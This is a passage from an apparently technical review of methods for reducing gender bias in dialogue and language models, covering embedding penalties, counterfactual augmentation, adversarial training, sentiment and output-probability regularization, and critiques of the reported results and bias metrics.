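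CDA lowered both diversity scores on both datasets, by 33% to 56%, and its models were less diverse than those trained with the penalty in every comparison. CDA leaves the vectors of male and female words separate, so it should have reduced diversity less than the penalty did if merging those vectors were the main cause of the loss. Something else about retraining must have made the CDA models less diverse, and it may also have affected the Twitter model trained with the penalty.

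The BLEU scores don't show the damage to quality that Liu, Wang and colleagues describe either. With the penalty, five of the six scores rose slightly, and BLEU-1 on Twitter fell by half a point. CDA lowered all six. BLEU is a weak test of conversation, since "Congratulations" and "Good for him!" are both sensible answers to news of a promotion but share no words. It also doesn't measure offensiveness. The Reddit model with the penalty scored better than the original on BLEU and distinct-n but gave about twice as many offensive replies, so a designer who looked only at these scores would have judged the retraining a success.

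The diversity scores come from the ordinary test sets, which contain 10,405 Twitter exchanges and 8,289 from Reddit, not from the parallel contexts. Each message occurs in only one version, so if the model would give the same reply to the version with the other gender, that duplicate is never generated and doesn't affect distinct-n. Many ordinary messages also mention no gender, and for those, merging has no direct effect on the encoder's input. The scores therefore mostly measure other effects of retraining and hardly measure response convergence.

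The distinct-1 scores may partly measure reply length as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not give the average length of the replies. If the Twitter model used as many different words with the penalty as without it, replies 47% longer would account for the whole fall in distinct-1. A model that repeats "I don't think she is" within one reply could well produce longer replies. On the same assumption, replies 30% shorter would account for the rise in distinct-1 on Reddit.

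All these models were extremely repetitive. If replies averaged ten words, the original Reddit model used only about 130 different words in all 8,289 replies, out of a vocabulary of 30,000, and the model trained with the penalty used about 190. On Twitter, the original model would have used about 790 and the model trained with the penalty about 540. Gaining or losing a few stock phrases could produce changes of this size. Current language models produce much more varied output, so the same absolute change would barely affect their diversity scores.

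### One trained model for each result

Neither paper mentions repeated training runs. Training a neural network involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two runs with identical settings produce different models. With 300,000 pairs of messages, the p-values can establish that one trained model treats two groups differently, but not that a second model trained the same way would do so. The researchers report no measure of uncertainty for distinct-n or BLEU.

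Results varied considerably between the two original Twitter models, even though they share the same design and training data. The model in the second experiment gave offensive replies about half as often as the one in the first, and its replies about women contained more than four times as many family words.

The test messages may account for some of this, since the first experiment took them from a separate Twitter dataset. But the two models trained without the penalty differ in offensiveness about as much as the models trained with and without it in the first experiment. Without several runs of each model, it would be unwise to conclude that the penalty made the first experiment's model less offensive or the Reddit model more offensive.

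The convergence result needs fewer repeat experiments than the diversity results because the proof predicts it and it held in all three gender models. Diversity rose in one case and fell in another, and the proof predicts neither change.

The choice of penalty weights also limits what these results show. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 and Liu, Wang and colleagues used 0.25, which they say they set "empirically" without listing other values they tried. Both weights merged the genders almost completely, so the published results include models with no penalty and models with nearly complete convergence, but nothing in between. Weights of 0.01 or 0.05 might have narrowed the gaps while leaving some replies different, or might have had hardly any effect until the vectors met. Without such intermediate models, nobody can say how much a given amount of convergence improves fairness.

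Liu and colleagues do not show how the results developed during training. They say that similar replies appear after sufficient training, which suggests that an earlier version of the model may have distinguished more between the groups. Saving the model at regular intervals and counting identical pairs each time would have shown whether the gaps closed before the replies converged.

### Later work

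No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. Liu, the first author of both papers, reprints both sets of results in a 2022 dissertation, with the same numbers and no additional penalty weights. A later chapter, on bias among the people who label training data, does average its results over five random starting points.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation* (Lau, 2021), a Cambridge master's thesis, adopts the fairness definition of Liu and colleagues and describes CDA. Lau worked with Blender 90M, a 90-million-parameter transformer dialogue model pretrained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Lau ruled out retraining it from scratch because of limited computing power, and instead tested a change to decoding and further training with labels that control gendered words.

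Other researchers adopted the measurements but not the penalty. *CHBias* (2023), a study of Chinese dialogue models, cites the first paper for its measures of bias. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had two copies of a dialogue model talk to each other after one gave a name associated with a gender or ethnic group. They reduced the resulting bias with three other methods. One of these scrambles names, and the penalty's word list does not include names.

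A related penalty has been through a test on DialoGPT, a transformer trained on 147 million conversation-like comments. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *More than Minorities and Majorities*, added a loss that compares the vectors of group words, such as t₁ and t₂, with the vector a of a negative word:

loss = |cos(t₁, a) − cos(t₂, a)|, summed over all pairs of groups

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The loss is zero if every group word is at the same angle to the negative word, even if the group words are far apart. For example, suppose the negative word a is (1, 0) and the group words t₁ and t₂ are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Both cosines are 0.6, so the loss is zero, but the group words are 1.6 apart and the embedding penalty would keep pulling them together.

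Zhao, Shi and colleagues measured how the probability the model assigned to biased sentences varied with the group mentioned. For gender, a statistic that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them fell from 2.46 to 0.02. For sexual orientation it fell from 1.91 to 0.72, but the average difference between pairs of groups, measured by a t-test, rose from 1.27 to 3.03. They didn't compare replies to parallel contexts, so their results don't show whether convergence occurred or whether this loss avoids it.

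The method closest to the original was used in a classifier. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) trained word vectors with a loss of α × d for similar words, where d is the ordinary, unsquared distance between them. This is the embedding penalty with α in place of k. A second term pushes unrelated words at least a fixed distance apart, which keeps the whole vocabulary from collapsing into one point. The researchers then froze the vectors and trained a transformer to predict from a description of a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Because the vectors were frozen, this training could not move the gender words apart again.

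The vectors for "male", "female" and their nearest neighbours became nearly equal, with no coordinate differing by more than 0.0003. For each of 50 sentences, Chen and colleagues then calculated how far the word vectors could move while the prediction provably stayed the same. If that distance was at least 0.0003, no exchange of gender words could change the prediction. A model with eight transformer blocks reached this threshold for 90% of the sentences, but one with ten blocks reached it for only 12%, although both predicted salaries with 88% accuracy.

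A failed proof doesn't establish that the larger model is unfair, because the method can miss a guarantee that does hold, and larger models are harder to verify. If the vectors had been exactly equal, every sentence would have passed in both models without any calculation. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to response diversity, because a salary classifier gives one of two answers and should give the same one whichever gender the description mentions.

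## Methods that remove less group information

Unlike a salary classifier, a dialogue model sometimes needs to distinguish "he" from "she". Some researchers have therefore penalized something narrower than the distance between paired words. Their targets include the gender component of neutral words such as "nurse", the sentiment of the text likely to follow, and the features of a reply that express prejudice.

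### Shrinking the gender component of neutral words

*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman, 2019) builds the correction of Bolukbasi and colleagues into the training of a recurrent language model, which continues a text instead of replying to a message. The method shrinks the gender component of gender-neutral words only and preserves the gender difference between "he" and "she".

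For pairs of words with embeddings uᵢ and vᵢ, they stack the half-differences (uᵢ − vᵢ)/2 as the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, finds the directions that account for most of these differences. They keep enough directions to cover half of the variation and write them as the columns of a matrix B. If the rows of N are the embeddings of the neutral words, the penalty is

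λ‖NB‖²

where ‖NB‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in NB, and λ is a weight like k. With a single gender direction g, this is λ times the sum of (w·g)² over all neutral words w.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "nurse" had moved to (1, 0.25) and g was (0, 1). The penalty for "nurse" is λ × 0.25², and gradient descent moves the word back toward (1, 0). The penalty doesn't pull "he" and "she" together. Because the projection is squared, a small gender component usually remains. The gender direction moves as the model learns, so the program recalculates B at every iteration.

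Bordia and Bowman report results for a penalty on the input vectors only, because penalizing the output vectors as well raised perplexity much more. They trained models on three collections of text and had each model generate about a million words. For every neutral word, they compared how often it occurred within ten words of female words and of male words. They fitted a line that predicts a word's bias in the generated text from its bias in the training text. The slope is 1 if the model reproduces the bias in full and 0 if the two biases are unrelated.

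| Weight λ | WikiText-2, slope | WikiText-2, perplexity | Penn Treebank, slope | Penn Treebank, perplexity | Daily Mail, slope | Daily Mail, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 67.67 | 0.40 | 62.56 | 0.22 | 118.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 67.84 | 0.34 | 62.69 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 67.78 | 0.31 | 62.83 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 67.89 | 0.33 | 62.48 | 0.19 | 116.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 69.07 | 0.39 | 62.50 | 0.14 | 116.19 |
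| 0.8 | 0.28 | 69.36 | 0.45 | 63.36 | 0.19 | 121.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 69.56 | 0.38 | 62.63 | 0.21 | 120.55 |

On WikiText-2, the slope falls from 0.29 to 0.20 at a weight of 0.01 but returns to 0.27 at 1.0, while perplexity rises from 67.67 to 69.56. These results are less orderly than the trade-off between bias and perplexity that Bordia and Bowman describe. At the best weight, perplexity rises by only 0.1 on WikiText-2 and 0.3 on Penn Treebank, and it falls on the Daily Mail articles. Above that weight, bias and perplexity mostly both get worse, which Bordia and Bowman attribute to instability in the model. The best weight for the Daily Mail is also fifty times as high as for the other two collections, so a designer has to search for the best weight for each collection.

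Scores for individual words change erratically as the weight increases. In the WikiText-2 models, "manager" starts at −1.60, a strong association with men, then scores −0.04 at a weight of 0.01, −1.08 at 0.5, −0.30 at 0.8 and −1.06 at 1.0. Chance may explain some of this variation, since the tables give one result per weight. The counting method also affects the results. When nearby words count for more than distant ones, the slope on WikiText-2 is closest to zero at weights of 0.1 and 1.0, not at 0.01.

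Bordia and Bowman's published lists also put "wife" with the male words and "husband" with the female ones. The swap does not affect the gender direction, because reversing the difference between two word vectors leaves it on the same line, but it would distort the bias scores if they used the same lists for counting.

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) raise a more serious objection in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*. They trained a similar model with this penalty on a larger sample of Daily Mail text and tuned its weight. The bias in the vectors of occupation words fell from 0.528 to 0.373, as intended, but the model's predictions became more biased. One measure, which compares the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "The doctor is a", rose from 1.447 to 1.861. Another, which compares the probability of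 each occupation after male and female words, rose from 97.8 to 108.7. Qian and colleagues were promoting a rival method that acts on output probabilities, but they also reported the penalty's strengths, including the lowest perplexity of any model they tested.

A model can still make gendered predictions after regularization shrinks the gender component of its word vectors, because "nurse" still has a different vector from other words. Later layers can identify the word from its other coordinates and learn that "she" often follows it. Giving two words identical vectors would prevent the model from treating them differently, but shrinking the gender component removes only one of the clues it can use.

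The penalty also does not apply to pronouns, so a dialogue model could still answer "he got promoted" with congratulations and "she got promoted" with an insult. The method preserves the difference between groups partly because it does not address the bias that Liu and colleagues measured. Neither Bordia and Bowman nor Qian and colleagues compared replies to parallel contexts.

Kaneko and Bollegala later extended the idea to transformers. Their method, described in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022), fine-tunes a model until the vectors of words such as "man" and "woman" are perpendicular to those of stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "nurse". This is stricter than making the stereotyped words perpendicular only to the difference between "man" and "woman", because a vector perpendicular to both is also perpendicular to their difference. The method can act on the last layer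 or on all layers. Acting on all layers makes it harder for later layers to restore the association. A second loss term keeps the model close to its original version.

In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) adapted four debiasing methods to the dialogue model DialoGPT. One makes the words for two groups, such as Muslims and Christians, equally distant from stereotyped words such as "terrorist", and resembles the loss that Zhao, Shi and colleagues later tested on the same model. Some of the four methods removed the model's measured religious bias and preserved its performance on dialogue tasks. But the researchers measured bias by the probability the model assigned to biased sentences, so the results do not show how its replies to the two groups compared.

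### Penalizing differences in predicted sentiment

Huang and colleagues trained two transformers much larger than the models above, one with 708 million parameters on 14.6 million news articles and one with 257 million parameters on Wikipedia. They wanted the sentiment of generated text to stay the same when a prompt names a different occupation, country or person.

Their first method, which they call embedding regularization, compares internal states instead of word vectors. Whenever the training text contains a sensitive word, such as "baker", the program replaces it with another from the same list, such as "accountant", and runs the model on both versions up to that word. It averages the states of the last two layers, which gives h for the original and h′ for the altered text, and adds

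λ × (1 − cos(h, h′))

to the loss. The penalty is zero when the two states point in the same direction. It covers only the last two layers at the position of the sensitive word. Later words can still draw on that word's states in earlier layers, so even a penalty of zero does not guarantee equal text.

A strong penalty can still make the generated text nearly identical. Huang and colleagues warn that the model may learn to ignore the sensitive word, and they give an example in an appendix, using a penalty weight of 1,000. With the same random seed, they gave the model two prompts about starting a new job, which differed only in whether the job was sheriff or designer. Both continuations began "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart", stayed nearly identical for most of their length, and had nothing to do with the job. This is response convergence in a model that samples its text,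 although the word vectors for "sheriff" and "designer" remained distinct.

Their second method, sentiment regularization, compares only the sentiment information in the two states. They train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a text is positive or negative. They then freeze the classifier, apply it to h and h′, and penalize the difference between its outputs.

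Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the first representing occupation and the second tone. The state is (1, 1) for the baker and (−1, 1) for the accountant. The cosine between them is 0, so embedding regularization gives a penalty of λ, even though the tone is the same. A classifier that uses only the second number produces the same output for both, so a penalty on the difference between its outputs is zero, and the model can still write about bread for the baker and taxes for the accountant.

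With either method, Huang and colleagues first train the language model normally. They then add the penalty and continue training on text that contains sensitive words, for a tenth as many steps and at a tenth of the learning rate. This second stage takes between 3 and 15 hours, far less time than retraining from scratch.

To test the models, they generated 1,000 continuations for every combination of a sensitive word and one of ten prompts. They counted a continuation as relevant if its sentence vector had a cosine above 0.4 with the prompt's vector, a measure that correlated at 0.72 with human judgments. They also counted how many continuations mentioned the sensitive word. For occupations, the news model gave these results:

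| Method | Weight λ | Perplexity | Relevant continuations | Continuations naming the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding regularization | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding regularization | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Embedding regularization | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment regularization | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment regularization | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
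| Sentiment regularization | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Both methods reduced the average sentiment distance between parallel prompts, and larger weights usually reduced it further. At similar levels of relevance, sentiment regularization was fairer.

Human raters confirmed the improvement on two pairs of prompts, with 50 continuations per prompt and a regularization weight of 100. Sentiment regularization cut the distance between "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you" from 0.333 to 0.056, and the remaining distance is no more than chance would typically produce in samples of this size. It cut the distance between "Libya is" and "Iceland is" from 0.291 to 0.155.

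The main objection to the narrower penalty is that it still makes the text less relevant. At a weight of 100, the share of relevant continuations about occupations fell by 40%, and fewer than half as many named the occupation. A penalty that affected only sentiment should not reduce relevance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the classifier isolates sentiment. They suggest that the program could compare the classifier's hidden layer, but that layer may also contain information about the occupation.

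How much the narrower penalty helps depends on the words involved. For first names in the Wikipedia model, sentiment regularization at a weight of 100 left 29.9% of continuations relevant, down from 33.1%. Embedding regularization left 25.4% relevant even at its lowest weight. For occupations in the same model, the two methods at a weight of 100 left almost equal shares relevant, at 22.6% and 23.7%, down from 40.3%.

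Perplexity does not reflect this damage. It stayed at 17.9 in the news model while the share of continuations naming the occupation fell from 9.9% to 2.4%. It hardly changed even on test articles containing a sensitive word. Most words in an article are predictable from the rest of the text, so ignoring one occupation word has little effect on average perplexity, however important that word is to a user's prompt.

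People can also disagree about which differences in sentiment are unfair. Huang and colleagues selected the countries that the original model wrote about most negatively or most positively, so their list includes Syria, Libya and Iraq as well as Denmark, Iceland and Finland. News about a country at war is more negative for good reason, but the penalty discourages this difference too. However, a model could describe every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man in equally positive sentences without increasing the penalty.

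### Separating acceptable from unacceptable gender features

*Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, proposes Debiased-Chat, which builds their distinction between unbiased and biased gender features into the model's training. It uses adversarial learning, which trains a model against a classifier trained to detect something the model should hide. Debiased-Chat is the only one of these designs that its inventors tested on replies to parallel contexts.

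The first stage trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and then reconstructs the sentence from them. The training sentences are the ones that passed the filter for offence, strong sentiment, and career and family words, about 288,000 from Twitter and 58,000 from Reddit. The autoencoder produces 200 numbers for gender features and 800 for semantic features, which should hold everything else. Four small classifiers enforce the division:

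| What the classifier predicts | What it uses | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of the person mentioned | Gender features | Success |
| Gender of the person mentioned | Semantic features | Failure |
| Other words in the sentence | Gender features | Failure |
| Other words in the sentence | Semantic features | Success |

On each batch, the program first trains the two adversarial classifiers to predict well. It then adjusts the autoencoder so that they fail.

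The gender classifier counts as failing when its prediction is close to 50–50. The paper uses the entropy of the prediction as the loss, which is 0.69 at 50–50 and 0 when the classifier is certain. Minimizing this loss, as the paper prescribes, would make the classifier more certain, so the formula presumably has the wrong sign.

To check the separation, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the finished features. Classifiers using the gender features were right for 97.1% of Twitter sentences and 99.96% of Reddit sentences. Those using the semantic features were right for 68.0% and 60.0%, which the researchers call only slightly better than guessing. The Twitter figure is well above 50%, but always guessing the more common gender could also exceed 50%, and the researchers do not report how common each gender was. If the semantic features still reveal gender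 in harmless sentences, the next stage will penalize some harmless differences.

The second stage starts from an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model and repeats this loop:

1. For two steps, the program trains an opposing classifier. The dialogue model replies to messages about men and women, the autoencoder splits each reply into its two sets of features, and the classifier learns to predict the message's gender from the semantic features.
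2. For two steps, it trains the dialogue model on the sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary loss on real replies. The second is low when another classifier can predict the gender from the reply's gender features. The third is meant to be low when the opposing classifier cannot predict it from the semantic features.
3. For one step, it trains the dialogue model normally on messages without gender words, so that its other replies do not deteriorate.

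The loop ends when the model passes the fairness test on a validation set.

Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing decision, so the classifiers' losses provide no gradient for adjusting the word probabilities. During these steps, the program uses Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of words that gradually concentrates on a single word.

The loss on the gender features has the opposite effect from the embedding penalty, because it trains the model to reveal the message's gender in its reply. The classifier can do no better than chance on the reply "Congratulations", which adds about 0.69 to the loss, while "She is a talented woman" adds almost nothing. Training therefore discourages neutral replies, even where they would be best.

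On the same 30,000 pairs of messages as the other methods, Debiased-Chat gave these results:

| Measurement | Twitter, men | Twitter, women | Twitter, p-value | Reddit, men | Reddit, women | Reddit, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 12.80% | 13.27% | 0.083 | 17.38% | 17.82% | 0.157 |
| Positive replies | 3.28% | 2.91% | 0.008 | 0.75% | 0.77% | 0.451 |
| Negative replies | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.763 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.639 |
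| Career words per 1,000 replies | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.398 | 150 | 113 | 0.216 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.317 |

The gap in offensive replies shrank by about 90% on both datasets, and offensive replies became less common for both genders, which neither CDA nor the embedding penalty achieved in this experiment. The gap in positive replies on Twitter fell from 7.5 percentage points to 0.4 but remained significant at p = 0.008, so the model failed that part of the test.

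The result for career words on Reddit is puzzling. The original model used 32% fewer of them in replies about women than in replies about men, and Debiased-Chat still used 25% fewer. If each reply contained at most one career word, a gap of this size would have a Z-score of about 13, far above the threshold for significance. Either a few replies repeat such words many times, or the reported p-value of 0.216 is an error.

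Debiased-Chat also had the highest lexical diversity of the models in the experiment. On Twitter, distinct-1 was 0.961%, compared with 0.760% for the original model, and distinct-2 was 3.459%, compared with 2.904%. On Reddit, distinct-1 rose from 0.158% to 0.344%. Relevance, measured by three BLEU scores, improved on all three for Reddit and on one for Twitter.

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in diversity to replies that differ more between men and women, but distinct-n scores cannot establish this because they do not compare replies to parallel contexts. Debiased-Chat also received extra training with a different optimizer. The paper does not include a comparison model with the same extra training but without the classifiers, so we cannot tell how much the classifiers contributed.

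The sample replies show both improvements and mistakes. The model replied "I know right?" to the complaint that "he" isn't cooking, and "I was just thinking about how much I love her" to the same complaint about "she". The replies differ and no longer include the original model's insult, but only the first fits the message. The model replied "He is a very handsome man" to the message about a sick boy. For the sick girl, it said that it loved her and twice called her a beautiful woman. Both replies comment on the child's looks and neither expresses sympathy, so the original model's reply about the boy, "I'm sorry to hear that", was better.

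Liu, Wang and colleagues present "handsome" and "beautiful" as unbiased gender features that their method encourages. But the autoencoder learns to treat anything that predicts gender in the filtered sentences as an unbiased gender feature. A sentence that links women with make-up or men with football passes the filter if it is mild in tone and avoids career and family words. The method can therefore reward the model for repeating such stereotypes, and some of the added diversity may consist of them. The fairness test would not reveal this, because it uses the same measurements as the filter.

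In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) aimed for replies that do not reveal gender. They used conversations from a fantasy game in which 73% of the gendered words were male. They labeled each training reply by whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither, and added the label to the model's input. The operator sets the label when the model is in use. They combined this method with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and newly written conversations.

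With the label set to "neither", human judges found the speaker's gender harder to guess than with the baseline model, and they found the conversations just as engaging. This is evidence that replies need not be gendered to be interesting, although the comparison used only 100 conversations and could have missed a modest difference. The labels control only the number of gendered words, so a reply with none can still be ruder when the message is about a woman. The neutral setting also rules out replies such as "Good for her!"

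### Stereotypes and facts in current language models

Debiased-Chat can succeed only if a model can lose its stereotypes about women and still use the fact that a queen is a woman. Several recent studies have tested whether large language models can do this.

In *Dual Debiasing* (2025), Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil edited trained Llama models instead of retraining them. They prove that erasing stereotypes leaves factual gender intact under certain conditions, one of which is that the two lie along perpendicular directions in the model's internal vectors. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in practice, so their method spares directions in which factual gender is much stronger than the stereotype. In the 12 edited layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method erased about 99% of the statistical link with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the link with factual gender.

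They then measured how strongly each kind of information influenced the model's choice between "he" and "she" after a profession. With no directions spared, the edited model kept 49% of the factual influence and 40% of the stereotyped influence. Sparing factual directions raised these figures to 64% and 49%. In Llama 3, it raised the factual influence from 47% to 63% and the stereotyped influence from 32% to 53%. Sparing factual directions therefore also restored a good deal of stereotyped influence, which in Llama 3 rose more than the factual influence did.

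*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports a better result for an erasure method called SPLICE, which preserved or increased the model's reliance on factual gender in a similar test on professions. Two earlier methods greatly reduced it. These tests involve choosing a single pronoun, which is much simpler than writing a whole reply.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 and Olmo that produce gendered predictions. For each type of prompt, they identified the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama, the connections for stereotyped prompts such as "The nurse identifies as" fully reproduced its performance on factual prompts such as "She identifies as". They concluded that stereotypical and factual gender information are "severely entangled".

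They also switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. A penalty applied during training could still work despite this entanglement in the finished model, because training can rearrange how the network stores information. Designers should test any of these methods on factual prompts as well as stereotyped ones, because the loss of factual knowledge in Llama would not appear in a benchmark that contains only stereotyped prompts.

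## Whether equal word vectors lead to equal treatment

Researchers who correct word vectors usually assume that a model built on them will treat people more equally. With the embedding penalty, this is certain only for messages that differ solely in merged words, which get the same reply. But people also mention each other by name or occupation and write in different dialects, and merging "he" and "she" leaves the vectors for those words distinct.

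### Gender in the remaining vectors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two sets of corrected vectors, GN-GloVe and those of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most toward each gender before the correction, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a clustering program to sort their corrected vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender lean in 92.5% of cases with the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues, compared with 99.9% before the correction, and in 85.6% with GN-GloVe, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gender-biased words and used it to predict the gender lean of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of them with the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and 96.5% with GN-GloVe.

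Both corrections act on a single gender direction, but the similarity between two words depends on all of the hundreds of dimensions in their vectors. Suppose that "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1, a dot product of 0.60, and a gender component of 0.2 each. Removing the gender component lowers the dot product by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, to 0.56, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raises it to 0.56/0.96, or about 0.58. "Nurse" is then still close to "receptionist", even though it is no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

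In both sets of vectors, names such as "Amy" and "Lisa" also remained significantly more associated with family words, and names such as "John" and "Paul" with career words. Gonen and Goldberg worry most about programs that never need a pronoun, such as a classifier that screens job applications and picks up gender from other words.

The embedding penalty merges the pronouns and does not act on "nurse" at all. As a result, the usual measures of vector bias stop working. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the bias of a word w by w·(he − she), which is zero for every word once the two pronouns share a vector. The most common measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), fails in the same way. For a word t it computes

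s(t) = average cos(t, male words) − average cos(t, female words)

and compares the results for two sets of words, such as jobs stereotyped as male and jobs stereotyped as female. If every male word has the same vector as its female counterpart, s(t) is zero for every t. The vectors then show no bias on this measure, however the jobs and names are arranged.

A dialogue model with merged pronouns can therefore still learn stereotypes about jobs, such as calling a nurse "she" and a surgeon "he" in its replies. The penalty's word list leaves out names, which can undo the effect of the merger even in messages that contain pronouns. Training might make the model rely more on names, since they are among its few remaining clues to gender. Neither dialogue experiment with the penalty tested this.

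Dialect is even harder for a method based on word pairs to handle, because no pair of vectors can represent a missing word. For example, African American English can leave out "is", as in "she late".

### Vector bias and task bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word vectors predicts bias in the models that use them. They trained vectors with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. They made the vectors more or less biased by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. For each version, they measured bias with WEAT, froze the vectors, and trained a model on them for a practical task. They measured task bias as the difference in that model's accuracy between groups.

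In coreference resolution, WEAT scores correlated moderately with task bias for word2vec but not for fastText. In hate speech detection, no relationship held across conditions, and some correlations were negative. Even the direction of the bias depended on the embedding algorithm. With unmodified fastText vectors trained on English tweets, the detector was 10 points more precise for hate speech against men than against women, but with word2vec vectors it was 4 points less precise.

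Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the word lists were the cause. For example, one standard WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs. They produced 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias and took the WEAT words from each task's own data. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations with task bias across both algorithms and three measures of accuracy.

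| Task and groups | WEAT with standard lists | WEAT with words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, men and women | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matching words, vector bias predicted task bias well in coreference resolution but not in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this may be because the model in the coreference test must decide which job a pronoun refers to, so the result depends directly on the words whose vectors WEAT compares, while whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole sentence. Even in coreference, a gap of about 10 points remained between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it when the WEAT score was zero.

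For the same reason, the embedding penalty's success in Liu and colleagues' gender test is poor evidence of how well it works on messages that show gender or dialect without using the listed words. The test swaps only words on the list.

For language models that compute a new vector for each context, the correlation between internal bias and task bias also depends on which datasets and measures researchers use. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested an internal measure that had correlated strongly with task bias when researchers applied both to the same dataset. When the internal measure was applied to a different dataset, the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several internal measures with bias in a task based on people's biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the task bias, but CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped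 sentences with altered versions, correlated less. These correlations are rough estimates because they come from only five models. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied only classification. They say text generation may be different, and cite evidence that the embedding layer had a stronger effect on gender bias in generated text than any other layer. Correcting vectors may therefore matter more for a dialogue model than for a hate speech detector.

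### Penalizing unequal output probabilities

A designer can also penalize unequal predictions directly. The gender-equalizing loss of Qian and colleagues compares the probabilities that a language model gives to the two words of each gender pair. At every position in the training text it adds

λ × (1/G) × Σ |log(p(fᵢ) / p(mᵢ))|

to the cross-entropy, where fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of pair i, G is the number of pairs, and λ is a weight. If "man" has a probability of 0.008 after "The doctor is a" and "woman" has 0.002, the pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39, to the sum. Equal probabilities contribute nothing.

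Like the unsquared embedding penalty, this penalty pulls with constant force until the difference is gone. Suppose that in real text the two words of a pair have a combined probability P in some context, and one of them makes up a share q of it. If the model could set each probability freely, the ordinary loss would resist equality with a force of P × |q − ½|, measured as a slope with respect to the log ratio of the two words' probabilities. The penalty's force is λ/G, where G is the number of pairs. With λ = 1 and the 223 pairs in the list Qian and colleagues used, that is 0.0045.

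After "The doctor is a", the resistance is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the penalty outweighs it and the two probabilities become equal. After "my mother said that", where "she" might have a probability of 0.3 and "he" 0.003, the resistance is about 0.15, so the share of "she" falls only from 99% to 97.5%. In principle, this penalty can therefore remove a weak stereotype and keep a pronoun that the context clearly requires.

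Qian and colleagues compared this penalty with CDA on their Daily Mail text. They used the two measures of bias in word probabilities described earlier and also measured how unevenly neutral words occurred near male and female words in generated text.

| Model | Perplexity | Gender words after occupations | Occupations after gender words | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117.8 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 0.531 |
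| CDA | 118.0 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 0.208 |
| Output penalty, λ = 0.01 | 118.6 | 0.111 | 9.3 | 0.492 |
| Output penalty, λ = 1 | 121.0 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.218 |
| Output penalty, λ = 0.5, with CDA | 118.0 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.205 |

At a weight of 0.01, bias in the gender words that followed occupations fell by 92%, but bias in the generated text fell by only 7%. Equal probabilities in short test phrases are therefore a poor guide to what the model writes at length, much as equal vectors are to its decisions. CDA, by contrast, cut bias in the generated text by 61% but left about half the bias in the test phrases. Combining the two methods gave the lowest bias on every measure, with almost no increase in perplexity.

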